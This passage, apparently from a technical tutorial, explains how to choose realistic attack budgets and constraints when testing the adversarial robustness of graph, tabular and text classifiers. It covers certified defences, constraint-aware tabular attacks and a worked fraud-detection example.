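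This is a big improvement, but whether the budget is reasonable depends on what determines a node's class. Citeseer's nodes have fewer than three neighbours on average, so 20 insertions can give a node about seven false neighbours for every real one. A model whose prediction still doesn't change must rely heavily on the features, which the attacker cannot change in this test. That is sensible if a paper's text determines its topic, but if the links define the class, the certificate proves that the model is over-robust. A model that ignores links is a useful baseline, because its certified accuracy against edge edits equals its clean accuracy at any budget.

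Instead of adding random noise, GNNCert and AGNNCert, which Lai and colleagues also tested, use a fixed rule to sort the edges into groups by the names of their endpoints. The model classifies the node once per group, using only that group's edges, and the most common answer wins. Each edit affects one group, so it changes at most one vote. If the winner leads by 40 votes to 15, each edit can narrow the gap by at most two, so 12 edits cannot change the result. This guarantee is certain, not probabilistic. Using more groups leaves fewer edges in each, and splitting Cora into 60 groups leaves about 88 per group. On Cora-ML, adding the repair step to GNNCert raised its certified accuracy by 13.9%, and AGNNCert with the same additions ran on a graph of more than two million nodes.

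### EvA's attack on certificates

An attacker can also target the certificates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used their evolutionary search, EvA, to find edits to Cora-ML that reduced the share of certified nodes in a smoothed model. The smoothing noise added each absent edge with probability 0.1% and deleted each existing edge with probability 40%. A node counted as certified if no three deletions could change its prediction. With a 5% edit budget, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so an operator checking it on labelled nodes would not notice the attack.

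The attack does not disprove any certificate. Each one covers the graphs within three deletions of the graph the operator supplies, and EvA changed that graph first, using a much larger budget. But the attack does undermine the use of certificates as a sign of trust. For example, if an operator accepts certified predictions automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers, an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers without causing any new errors.

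If an attacker has already added edges to a graph, deleting them recovers the clean graph. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a certificate against deletions can therefore cover the clean graph too. If a node is certified against three deletions, its prediction is the same as on the clean graph, provided the attacker added no more than three edges and deleted none. An operator who suspects fake links should therefore certify against deletions, which is also easier than certifying against additions.

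### A proof about the wrong set

If the admissible set includes inputs whose true label has changed, a certificate guarantees that the model keeps its old prediction on them, as happened with the certified digit classifier that disagreed with people. A better proof technique makes this worse, because it extends the guarantee to more graphs whose true label has changed. The label check should therefore come before the certificate and use the same budget and fragile edges.

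The permitted set can also be too small. A proof that no deletion changes a prediction is of little use against a fraudster who can open new accounts and link them to anyone. The attacker's abilities should decide which edits the proof covers, even though additions are much harder to certify than deletions. If a proof for the realistic set is infeasible, a strong attack on that set is more informative than a certificate for an easier one.

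Exact verifiers can also report failures that no attacker could cause. Liu and colleagues found that adding or deleting one edge in a MUTAG molecule could make a network wrongly predict that the molecule has the property in question. They note that some of the edited graphs are not valid molecules. Adding a constraint that edited graphs must be valid molecules would remove those cases, and might let the verifier prove robustness where it had reported a failure.

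## Setting limits for data that mix numbers, categories, text and links

Many classifiers take records that no single norm or edit budget fits. A loan application contains amounts, dates and categories, and a social-media account has text and links as well. The tester can set a separate limit for each kind of data and allow only inputs that satisfy every limit.

### Sorting the columns of a table

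The first job is to decide what the attacker could do to each column. For a loan application, the result might look like this:

| Type | Example | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Date of birth | None |
| One-directional | Credit enquiries on file | Can rise but not fall |
| Integer | Number of dependants | Whole steps within a range |
| Continuous | Monthly income | Any amount up to a cap |
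| Categorical | Occupation | A switch to another listed value |
| Derived | Debt divided by income | Whatever its source columns imply |

A column can have more than one type. The number of credit enquiries, for instance, is also an integer.

Derived columns, which are computed from other columns, cause trouble because an attack can easily change them independently. Suppose an applicant has debts of $12,000 and an income of $40,000, so the debt-to-income ratio is 0.30. Overstating the income by $2,000 lowers the ratio to about 0.286. An attack that changes the ratio directly might set it to 0.25 and leave debts and income alone, so the record contradicts itself. The search should change only the source columns and recompute the rest. A limit on the number of changed columns should also count the false income once, however many derived columns change with it.

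Few attacks cover all of this. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. Of these, 33 kept fixed the columns an attacker cannot change, 38 enforced types and ranges, 28 enforced relations between columns, and only 13 did all three.

An edit can produce a valid record and still change its true label. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed", which changes one column but would rightly lead a lender to refuse the loan. As with edited links in a graph, the label changes only if the edit reflects a real change. An applicant who loses a job becomes a riskier borrower, but inventing a job on the form doesn't change the applicant's risk, so the model's prediction should stay the same. The tester has to decide for each column whether an edit reflects a real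 change.

The review also reports that Kireev and colleagues think preserving the label is the wrong requirement for tables. In their view, the threat is real whenever an adversary gets the desired result with a feasible record, even if the label has changed. That is a fair way to measure what an attacker gains, but not the model's mistakes, because a lender that approves someone whose finances have truly improved has made no mistake.

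### Distances between categories

Most neural networks receive a category as one-hot columns, with a 1 for the value that applies and 0s elsewhere. If the choices are nurse, midwife and pilot, a nurse is (1, 0, 0) and a midwife is (0, 1, 0). Switching from nurse to midwife adds (−1, 1, 0), which has an l-2 length of √2, about 1.41. Switching from nurse to pilot is a change of the same length, although a nurse's job is much closer to a midwife's than to a pilot's.

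A number scaled to run from 0 to 1 can move by 0.01. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, point out that this imbalance forces an attack either to leave categories almost alone or to allow very large changes elsewhere. The table shows why no single l-2 radius works well:

| l-2 radius | Most categories that can switch | Furthest that one number can move |
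|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Half its range |
| 1.5 | 1 | Its whole range |
| 2 | 2 | Its whole range |

Their own attack avoids the problem by compressing each record into a short list of continuous numbers, altering that list, and decoding it into a new record. The new records tend to resemble real data. But the decoder may change a date of birth even when the attack has altered nothing, so the tester still has to check each new record against the column limits.

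Another option is Gower's distance, which divides each numerical difference by the column's range, scores a category as 0 if it matches and 1 if it does not, and averages over the columns. In a table of ten columns, a $5,000 change in an income with a range of $100,000 contributes 0.05 and a change of occupation contributes 1, so the average is 0.105. This puts all the columns on one scale, but it treats midwife and pilot as equally far from nurse.

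The simplest remedy is to limit category switches separately. A tester might allow one switch per record and list the permitted alternatives for each value, or weight each switch by how hard it is to fake.

### Attacks that ignore the encoding

An attack designed for images treats one-hot columns as ordinary numbers. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran one such attack, HopSkipJump, on a classifier of network traffic. Each of the 1,000 test records had one connection state, so the State columns should have held only 0s and 1s, with 1,000 active states in total. After the attack, values in those columns reached 247,739, and the number of active states exceeded 8,000.

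The researchers also ran a version that rounded whole-number columns and kept only the largest value in each one-hot group. A third attack, A2PM, uses value ranges and category combinations taken from the data.

| Attack | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, no constraints | 81.8% |
| HopSkipJump, repaired at the end | 42.9% |
| A2PM | 89.2% |

A2PM's result shows that the model is still vulnerable to valid records, despite the fall from 81.8% to 42.9%. The repaired attack searched among impossible records and converted them to valid ones only at the end, whereas A2PM searched for valid records throughout.

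Silva and colleagues combine several measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100 that gives little weight to unrealistic examples. The model scored 73 in the worst case, or "robust", when tested with only the unconstrained attacks, but 13, or "not robust", with the constrained attacks and A2PM. Discounting impossible examples after the search therefore made a weak model look strong, a danger the researchers point out. The tester should apply the column rules during the search.

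Even A2PM's examples passed only some of the necessary checks. Its rules covered types, ranges and categories, but did not ensure that an attacker could change a connection's protocol and still carry out the intrusion.

### Learning the rules from data

Writing down every relation between columns takes expert knowledge. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that learns relations from the training data instead. It uses denial constraints, which are lists of conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For example, a constraint might rule out two people in the same state where one earns more but pays a lower tax rate. If a training record shows an income of $50,000 taxed at 20%, an altered record from that state with $60,000 taxed at 18% breaks the constraint.

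Real data contain mistakes and odd cases, so CaFA accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training records violate it. It then has to choose how many rules to keep. Using a bank's marketing data, the researchers measured how many genuine records satisfied every rule and how many deliberately corrupted records broke at least one. They compared the results with those of an older method, Valiant's algorithm.

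| Rules | Genuine records accepted | Corrupted records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm, 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set of 5,000. It still rejects nearly 12% of real customers, so an attack limited by these rules cannot use some records that could exist. Learned rules tend to forbid records that are only rare, and hand-written rules can do the same. One rule that the researchers used as ground truth for this dataset requires students to be single and at most 35 years old, although 0.2% of the records break it.

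The attack on each record has three stages:

1. **Perturb.** Follow the gradient as in projected gradient descent, but scale each step to the column's range. Round whole numbers during the search, and for each category choose the value that the gradients so far favour most. Keep every number within one thirtieth of its column's range from the clean value.
2. **Use fewer columns.** Find the changed column that contributes least to the attack, fix it at its clean value, and run the first stage again. Repeat until the attack stops improving or reaches its limit on rounds.
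3. **Repair.** If the record breaks a learned rule, free up to half of its columns and ask a constraint solver for values that satisfy all the rules and the size limits. Test the repaired record on the model, because the repair may have undone the attack.

The first two stages represent the attacker's effort, measured by the size of each change and the number of columns changed. Only the size has a firm limit, since CaFA reduces the number of changed columns without capping it. A tester who wants a clearly defined set of allowed changes should cap that number too. Scaling the size limit by a column's range also needs care, because one extreme record can stretch the range. If incomes run from zero to $3 million, a limit of one thirtieth of the range is $100,000.

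The next table shows the share of test records that each attack turned into misclassified records that satisfied all the learned rules. The models were ordinary neural networks that detected phishing pages, predicted who would buy a bank product, or predicted who had a high income.

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projected gradient descent | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
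| CaFA, stage 1 only | 19.3% | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| CaFA, stages 1 and 3 | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| CaFA, all stages | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

Ordinary projected gradient descent had almost no size limit and fooled the models every time, but hardly any of its records satisfied the rules. The repair stage made many more records valid but fooled the models less often. On the phishing data, it raised the share of records that satisfied the rules from 19% to 88% and lowered the share that fooled the model from almost 100% to 79%. Adding the second stage did little harm to the results except on the phishing data, where it also cut the average number of changed columns from 5.5 to 3.1.

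These rates depend heavily on the rules. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded about 78% of the time with a much weaker set of rules and about 30% with its usual set. A success rate under learned rules therefore means little without the rules' acceptance and rejection rates.

The researchers also tried to rewrite 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the attack's output, and about 55% of them evaded the detector. One page needed a web address with one more character and one fewer digit, plus an email function in code that never runs, and visitors would have seen no difference. In this small trial, attacks that followed the learned rules were no easier to turn into real pages than attacks that only kept the number of changed columns low, because the rules had missed subtler relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links.

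### How norm-based attacks behave on tables

Norms remain the usual choice despite these problems. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 34 of the 53 studies used an l-p norm as part of the attack's objective. Only 6 considered whether the changes preserved meaning, and only 11 considered whether the result would look plausible.

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, compared five attacks on 11 datasets and four kinds of model. Three of the attacks limit the l-infinity length of the change, and the other two, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, look for a small l-2 change. The l-infinity attacks generally fooled the models more often. They also produced far more outliers, meaning records unusually far from the rest of the data once correlations between columns are taken into account. These were the outlier rates on the three datasets that mix numbers and categories:

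| Dataset | l-infinity attacks | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Close to 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

The norm only partly explains the outliers. In this comparison, the l-infinity attacks had a radius of 0.3 on columns scaled from 0 to 1, so they could change every number by up to 30% of its range. The researchers chose radii at which attack success typically stopped rising, which suits a comparison of attacks but is unrelated to plausibility. A smaller radius would presumably have produced fewer outliers.

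The results for categories are more worrying because four of the five attacks on neural networks barely changed the one-hot columns. A model could therefore pass a test with these attacks and still fail when someone changes an occupation.

The exception was projected gradient descent, which changed about half of the one-hot columns. Adult has 8 categorical features spread over 99 one-hot columns, and switching a feature's category changes two columns, so a valid record can differ from the original in at most 16 columns, or 16%. The attack must therefore have broken the encoding in many records.

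For a table of this size, a tester can try every way of switching one or two categories. A record in Adult has 91 possible single switches and fewer than 4,100 pairs. Running projected gradient descent on the numerical columns after each switch would cover both categorical and numerical changes and keep every candidate's encoding valid.

In the same benchmark, the success rate of an l-infinity attack against one model fell from 100% to about 40% on one dataset as the radius grew. A larger radius allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the drop was due to a weak search. Cutting the step size and doubling the number of steps fixed it. Running each attack at several radii is an easy way to catch this kind of failure.

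### Graphs whose nodes have features

An attacker on a graph may be able to edit both the links and the information about each node. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, put both under one pooled budget:

(sum of absolute feature changes) + (number of changed edges) ≤ Δ

If the features are 0s and 1s that record which words a paper contains, a budget of 5 allows changes to five edges, five words or any mixture that adds up to five. This is simple, and you can see from the edits the attack chooses which kind does more damage. It also assumes that adding a word is as hard as adding a citation.

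With continuous features, the pooled sum depends on the units. Suppose each account has an average purchase value and the budget is 5. If the value is recorded in dollars, changing it by $5 for one account uses the whole budget. If it is recorded in thousands of dollars, the same budget allows a $5 change to each of 1,000 accounts.

Separate limits avoid this:

- at most Δ changed edges in the whole graph
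- at most bᵥ edge changes at node v
- a change of at most ε × sⱼ in feature j of any one node, where sⱼ is the scale of that feature
- at most m nodes with altered features.

The last limit is easy to forget. Without it, an attacker can still adjust every node in the graph at once, even with a small cap on each node.

A pooled budget makes sense if the attacker pays for everything from the same funds. The tester can then extend the difficulty scores for edges to features, for example by pricing a fake link at $2 and a false profile entry at $10. The attacker may still be unable to exceed some limits however much they spend, so the tester can combine the pooled budget with those limits.

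Many attacks also don't make every kind of change that a pooled budget allows. When Ngo and colleagues allowed a single unit of change on Cora, the strongest attack, PRBCD, made a graph convolutional network misclassify 32% of the chosen nodes. PRBCD edits only edges, so the figure is not evidence about feature changes. Testing edge changes alone, feature changes alone and then both is worthwhile, since Chen and colleagues found that editing a paper's text and citations together did more damage than editing either alone.

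### Scaling the feature caps

For continuous node features, a common choice for sⱼ is the standard deviation of the feature. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can move each feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. This makes the cap independent of units but, as with other continuous features, the spread between nodes may be a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

Skewed data make this worse. If five accounts have average purchases of $10, $12, $15, $20 and $5,000, the standard deviation is about $2,000. A cap of a tenth of that would let the attacker raise the first account from $10 to about $210. The typical distance from the median is $5, so a cap based on it would be much tighter. Another option is to take logarithms first, which turns the cap into a limit on percentage change.

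Standard deviations are a poor scale for 0/1 features. A word that appears in half of all papers has a standard deviation of 0.5, so adding it is a change of two standard deviations. A word that appears in 1% of papers has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so adding it is a change of about ten. A cap of three standard deviations would therefore allow adding the common word but not the rare one, for reasons unrelated to the attacker. Limiting the number of flips is better.

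### Relaxing binary features to a continuous ball

Searching over flips is hard, so some attacks replace the flip budget with a continuous one. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) uses the Frobenius norm, the l-2 length of a matrix's entries treated as one long list. Since 100 flips have an l-2 length of 10, a ball of radius 10 contains every attack within a budget of 100 flips.

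The norm ball also includes many changes that are impossible in this data. It would let an attacker change 10,000 entries by 0.1 each, or raise a single entry from 0 to 10, even though each entry can only be 0 (word absent) or 1 (word present).

In exchange, the best attack on a simplified, linear version of the network has an exact formula. It shifts every node's features in the same direction, which depends only on the network's weights, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's degree plus one. On Cora with a budget of 100 flips, the features of a node with three neighbours would change by a total length of 0.17. No real attacker could make that change, because flipping a single word has length 1.

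To get a real attack, Mafi and colleagues use the formula to score possible flips, then make the highest-scoring ones the budget allows. On Cora and Citeseer, their method beat Nettack in all 20 targeted comparisons and ran up to about 70 times faster, so the relaxation is a good guide for a search.

The relaxed optimum is less reliable as a bound on the damage to the real network. It is an upper limit for the linear network, and the paper extends that limit to the real one, but this step can fail. For example, a graph might have one node with one 0/1 feature, and the network might have two hidden units with weights of 1 and −1 and an output that adds them. In the linear version the units always cancel, so no change has any effect. The real network replaces negative values with 0 before adding, so flipping the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. A tester who needs a guarantee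 for the real network should use one of the certificates described earlier.

### Edit distance and word substitution in text

For text classifiers, the two most common limits count changed characters or changed words. Character edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters that turns one text into another. It suits an attacker who uses misspellings to get past a spam or abuse filter, but it says little about meaning. Take the sentence "The treatment is now recommended":

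| Change | Character edits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "recommended" becomes "recomended" | 1 | Same |
| "now" becomes "not" | 1 | Reversed |
| "recommended" becomes "advised" | 9 | Nearly the same |

A budget of one character can allow an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning while excluding a harmless synonym. One practical rule is to reject any edit that produces a different dictionary word. This allows misspellings but prevents an edit from turning another word into "not". A passage of 100 letters has only about 5,000 single-letter edits, so the tester can try them all and have people read the ones that fool the model.

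A word-substitution set lists the permitted replacements for each word. If ten words in a sentence each have four alternatives, the attacker can write 5¹⁰ sentences, or nearly 10 million. Allowing at most two substitutions cuts this to 761. A common search method ranks the words by how much removing each one changes the model's score, then tries replacements for the most important ones first. Evolutionary search is another option.

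The quality of the test depends on the lists of allowed replacements. Many testers build them from word vectors, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often do, so a word's nearest neighbours can include its opposite. Synonyms also depend on context: "good" can replace "fine" in "a fine performance" but not in "a parking fine". Replacements should always come from the original word's list, because if an attack may replace a replacement, a chain of near-synonyms can drift far from the original meaning.

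### Guarantees over declared substitutions

After declaring the lists, the tester may be able to prove that no permitted combination changes the prediction. The simplest case is a classifier that adds up a score for each word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero.

| Word | Score | Lowest-scoring substitute | Possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 1.2 | decent, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| film | 0.1 | movie, 0.0 | 0.1 |
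| funny | 1.0 | amusing, 0.7 | 0.3 |
| slow | −0.9 | sluggish, −1.4 | 0.5 |

The original total is 1.4. With two substitutions, the attacker can lower it by at most 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which leaves 0.1, so the prediction must stay positive. If all four words can change, the total can fall to −0.3 and the guarantee fails. The calculation is exact because each word contributes separately, and it takes four comparisons instead of a search through every possible altered sentence.

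A neural network combines words in more complicated ways, but a verifier can still compute ranges layer by layer, as GNNev does for graphs. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the verifier starts with the smallest and largest value of each number across the permitted words. If the lowest score for the correct class in the final ranges is above the highest score for any other class, no permitted sentence changes the prediction.

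These ranges include combinations that match no word. If two permitted words have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), the ranges also allow (1, 1). The proof may therefore fail for a robust model, and it fails more often as the lists of permitted words grow.

Voting, which some graph certificates use, also works for text. For a 20-word sentence, the method makes 190 copies, each showing a different pair of words and hiding the other 18. The model classifies every copy, and the most common class becomes the prediction. Suppose there are two classes and the model assigns 152 copies to one of them. An attacker who replaces three words can affect only the 54 copies that show at least one of those words, so at least 98 copies keep their class and the prediction stays the same. If the attacker replaces four words, only 82 copies are guaranteed to keep their class, which is less than half.

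This proof holds for any replacement words, including "not" in place of "now", so it guarantees over-robustness. The tester can claim the guarantee only for the declared substitutions, but the vote will still be insensitive to the others. A model that sees two words at a time may also be too inaccurate to use.

As with graphs, the permitted set can also be too small. If the lists contain no misspellings, a proof over them does not cover inputs such as "f1ne".

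### Matching limits to data

A record that combines several of the kinds of data below needs every limit that applies to it, plus any rules that connect them.

| Data | Limit | Search method | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels and similar readings | Norm ball within the valid range | Projected gradient descent from several starts | Giving a radius without its scale |
| Numbers in a table | A cap for each column, based on cost or measurement error | Projected gradient descent with scaled steps and rounding | Using one radius for unscaled columns |
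| Categories | Number of switches and a list of permitted values | Try every switch or pair of switches | Treating one-hot columns as free numbers |
| Derived columns | None of their own | Change the sources and recompute | Changing them directly |
| Links | Global and local edit budgets | Greedy search, PRBCD or LRBCD, and EvA | Taking a percentage of all node pairs |
| Continuous node features | A cap for each feature and a limit on altered nodes | Projected gradient descent | Adding raw units to edge counts |
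| 0/1 node features | Flips per node and in total | Greedy or relaxed search, ending in whole flips | Reporting fractional changes as an attack |
| Words | Declared substitutes and a maximum number of changes | Most important words first, or evolutionary search | Letting opposites into the lists |
| Characters | Edits per word, excluding other real words | Try every single edit, then greedy search | Assuming that one edit keeps the meaning |

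## A payment network worked through, and how to report the result

Suppose a payment company wants to test a fraud detector that classifies 10,000 accounts using their details and the payments between them. An attacker controls three fraudulent accounts and wants the detector to label them honest. The attacker can send new payments from those accounts but cannot erase or alter any record. The company, prices and limits are invented.

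### Which payments the attacker can add

The 10,000 accounts form 49,995,000 pairs. Each of the attacker's three accounts belongs to 9,999 pairs, for a total of 29,997. Subtracting the three pairs among the attacker's own accounts, which are counted twice, leaves 29,994 pairs the attacker can reach, or 0.06% of all pairs. A test that let the attack edit any pair would model someone who can make strangers pay each other. *RoBCtrl* (2025), which attacks detectors of social-media bots, likewise argues that attacks assuming unrestricted edits are infeasible for bot developers, because they control only a few accounts and interactions.

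Payments also have a direction, and this attacker can only send them. Since money can move either way between the attacker's own accounts, there are 29,997 possible routes from a sender to a receiver. Each route can carry any number of payments, so the network is a multigraph, a graph that allows several edges between the same two nodes. A 0/1 adjacency matrix cannot represent a multigraph because a second payment along the same route would leave the matrix unchanged. The test should use a list of payments instead.

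### A budget in money

*A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) points out that the number of changed edges is only a rough measure of cost, since adding an edge costs a real attacker a different amount from removing one. Added payments differ among themselves too. If the company charges a fee of $0.50 per payment, money sent to a stranger is gone, but money sent to another of the attacker's accounts costs only the fee. The budget is then

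sum over new payments of (fee + share lost × amount) ≤ B

where the share lost is 1 for a stranger and 0 for the attacker's own accounts. An accomplice who keeps a tenth would have a share of 0.1. With B = $200, the attacker can afford very different numbers of payments:

| Kind of payment | Cost of each | Number affordable |
|---|---|---|
| $20 to strangers | $20.50 | 9 |
| $1 to strangers | $1.50 | 133 |
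| Any amount between own accounts | $0.50 | 400 |

No single edge count describes this attacker, but a count is useful as a second limit if the company caps the number of payments. Suppose it allows 50 payments per account per week and the test covers one week. The attacker can then make at most 150 payments, which rules out the 400 in the last row but not the 133 above it.

Prices like these are usually guesses. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) studies fraud detectors on graphs with several kinds of link, where each kind has its own cost for adding and for deleting. These costs represent relative difficulty, not money, and are assumed rather than measured. The paper shows that raising any cost can only shrink the set of attacks that fit the budget, so overestimating costs can make a detector look more robust than it is, but never less. A tester who thinks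 the fee is between $0.10 and $0.50 should therefore use $0.10. Only the ratio of costs to budget matters, so doubling both leaves the set of allowed attacks unchanged.

### Amounts, dates and averages

Each new payment must be for a valid amount, say $1 to $1,000 in whole cents, and no more than the sender's balance. The balance limit is needed because the budget hardly restricts transfers between the attacker's own three accounts. For $1.50 in fees, the attacker can send $1,000 from the first account to the second, then to the third, and back to the first, which adds $1,000 to the totals each account has sent and received. New payments must also be dated within the test week, since the attacker cannot backdate them.

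The detector probably uses summaries such as the average payment. These are computed from the payments, so the attack should only recompute them, not change them directly. An account with four payments averaging $900 has sent $3,600. Adding twenty $1 payments to strangers lowers the average to about $151 and costs the attacker $30. A norm limit on the average would probably have ruled out a change that large, although it is one of the cheapest the attacker can make.

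### Whether the label survives

The label needs a definition that the new payments cannot affect, such as "the holder knowingly took part in fraud." Under this definition, the attacker's account stays fraudulent after paying honest shops, and a stranger's account stays legitimate after unknowingly receiving stolen money. "Has received stolen money" is a worse definition. It would keep the attacker's account fraudulent, because the attacker cannot erase the old records, but it would also let the attacker make a stranger's account fraudulent by sending it stolen money.

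Investigators should still review a sample of altered accounts, mixed with unaltered ones as in the label-checking procedure described earlier. They may find cases the definition missed, such as an attacker whose new payments refund every victim.

### Running the test

One added payment is easy to search exhaustively. With five possible amounts on each route, there are about 150,000 candidates, which take two and a half minutes to check at 1,000 graphs a second. For larger budgets, greedy search should rank payments by damage per dollar. In relaxed search, the projection should subtract μ times each payment's cost, instead of subtracting the same μ from every value. For example, if two payments both have a value of 0.8, cost $1.50 and $0.50, and share a budget of $1, then μ is 0.24. The new values are 0.44 for the $1.50 payment and 0.68 for the $0.50 payment.

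Three accounts are too few for a reliable measurement, so the tester should repeat the attack on many groups of three known fraudulent accounts. Before the attacks, the tester should use clean data to set the score above which the detector flags an account. Counting the honest accounts that the detector newly flags is also useful, because payments from fraudsters may make the recipients look suspicious.

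This set leaves out simpler attacks of the kind Gilmer and colleagues warn about. For example, the attacker might open a fourth account, which requires a separate test with injected nodes.

### A published test that redirects payments

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) also attack a payment multigraph in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, but their attacker redirects payments instead of adding them. Each edit replaces the receiver of one payment and keeps its sender, amount and date. This fits a launderer who is still deciding where to send the money, but not the attacker above, whose past payments are already on record. Neither set of allowed edits contains the other, since only redirecting takes a payment away from its original receiver and only adding increases the number of payments.

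Ordinary relaxed search assigns one value to each pair of nodes, so it would merge all the payments between two accounts. In the money-laundering data that Heijmans and colleagues use, over 91% of payments run between accounts with more than one payment in the same direction. Their attack therefore uses an incidence matrix, with a row for each account and a column for each payment. Each column contains −1 for the sender, 1 for the receiver and 0 for every other account.

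For each payment, the attack learns a probability p of redirecting it and a share Q for each candidate receiver. The original receiver's entry becomes 1 − p, and each candidate's entry becomes p × Q. If p is 0.4 and two candidates have shares of 75% and 25%, the original receiver gets 0.6 and the candidates get 0.3 and 0.1. The projection and the final random draws work as in ordinary relaxed search.

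The smallest dataset has about 5.1 million payments and 515,000 accounts, so a search over all pairs of payments and accounts would need some 2.6 trillion values. Heijmans and colleagues avoid this by adapting PRBCD's random blocks. Restricting the attacker to realistic edits helps even more. The test period contains 1,611 illicit payments, and 6,357 accounts have some link to laundering, which leaves about 10 million pairs, few enough for the attack to process all at once.

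The researchers tested both a restricted and an unrestricted attacker. They measured PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged payments that are illicit) against recall (the share of illicit payments flagged). Accuracy would be useless here because only about 0.1% of the payments in that dataset are illicit, so a detector that flagged nothing would be about 99.9% accurate.

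| | Restricted attacker | Unrestricted attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that can move | Illicit ones | Any |
| New receivers | Accounts linked to laundering | Any account |
| Largest budget | 50% of illicit payments | 10% of all payments |
| Size of that budget on the smallest dataset | About 800 payments | About 86,000 payments |
| Fall in PR-AUC | Up to a fifth | 39% to 70% |

The unrestricted result looks far more alarming, but it is weak evidence of what launderers could do. Random redirection with the same budget lowered PR-AUC by 19% to 64%, so much of the damage came from scrambling the graph. Under the restricted rules, random redirection did much less harm than the optimised attack. Budgets of up to 5% of the illicit payments lowered the detector's PR-AUC by less than 5%. At the largest budget, a detector using a second kind of network lost about 3% on one dataset and 24% on the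 other, so the "fifth" is not a general figure.

The restricted rules also make the labels easier to defend. A redirected payment still moves money between criminal accounts, so it is still illicit. An unrestricted attacker can send an illicit payment to an honest person, and the payment keeps its illicit label in the test. However, even the restricted rules give the attacker a lot of freedom, because they let one attacker use every account linked to laundering, while separate gangs would presumably have only their own.

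The choice of perturbation set also affected training. Heijmans and colleagues trained the detector against restricted attacks on 20% of illicit payments. At a budget of 50%, this detector lost only about as much as the undefended detector lost to random redirection, and its clean PR-AUC changed by at most 1.3 points. Training against unrestricted attacks, which include edits no launderer can make, lowered clean PR-AUC by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four datasets, the resulting detector was worse than the undefended one until the attacker redirected more than 2% of all payments.

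They also tried a plausibility rule on artificial graphs. It penalised attacks that changed the number of two- and three-payment cycles, which a bank might monitor. With 10% of payments redirected, the average PR-AUC fell from 99% to 79.5% without the penalty and to 80.4% with it, so attacks that kept those counts steady did almost as much damage.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

The first thing to look for in a published test is whether the attack took the defence into account. For years, most tests on graphs used attacks that ignored it. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, picked seven that covered the range of strategies. They then designed an attack for each. Measured robustness fell by 40% on average, and almost half of the seven did worse than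 an undefended graph convolutional network.

SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns, failed most badly. The simplification had removed most of the edges added by earlier attacks, so Mujkanovic and colleagues weighted each possible edge by how well it would survive and attacked with those that would. Accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 9% when they changed 5% of the edges at test time, and to 24% when they changed 2.5% before training.

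GNNGuard, which reduces the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes, shows how a weak test can reverse a conclusion. The researchers scored each model over a range of budgets, so that 0 means no better than ignoring the edges and 1 means perfect accuracy. These are the scores for test-time attacks on Cora-ML:

| Model | Attack designed for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | The undefended network | 0.39 |
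| GNNGuard | GNNGuard | 0.15 |
| Undefended network | The undefended network | 0.21 |

Someone who had reused the undefended network's attack would have concluded that GNNGuard nearly doubled robustness. Against its own attack, it made things worse.

Adapting an attack often means restricting the search to edges that the defence keeps, as in the edge-filter example earlier. If part of the defence blocks gradients, the tester can replace it with a smoother version during the search, then measure the result on the original defence. Finding a first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for SVD-GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their altered graphs as a quick preliminary test. A model that fails on them is not robust, but passing proves little, since SVD-GCN would have partly passed on the graphs designed for the other models.

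A paper has probably skipped this step if it names an attack without specifying which model's gradients the attack used, or if it evaluates every defence on the same altered graphs.

### Memorising the clean graph

Many graph tests are transductive, which means that the model trains on a graph that already contains the test nodes but not their labels. A model can then become perfectly robust by storing the clean graph and using it in place of any edited one. Gosch and colleagues prove that, if the model has the lowest possible clean error, this method is an optimal solution to the usual robust training problem. It would be useless in a bank, because the model would also ignore every genuine new payment.

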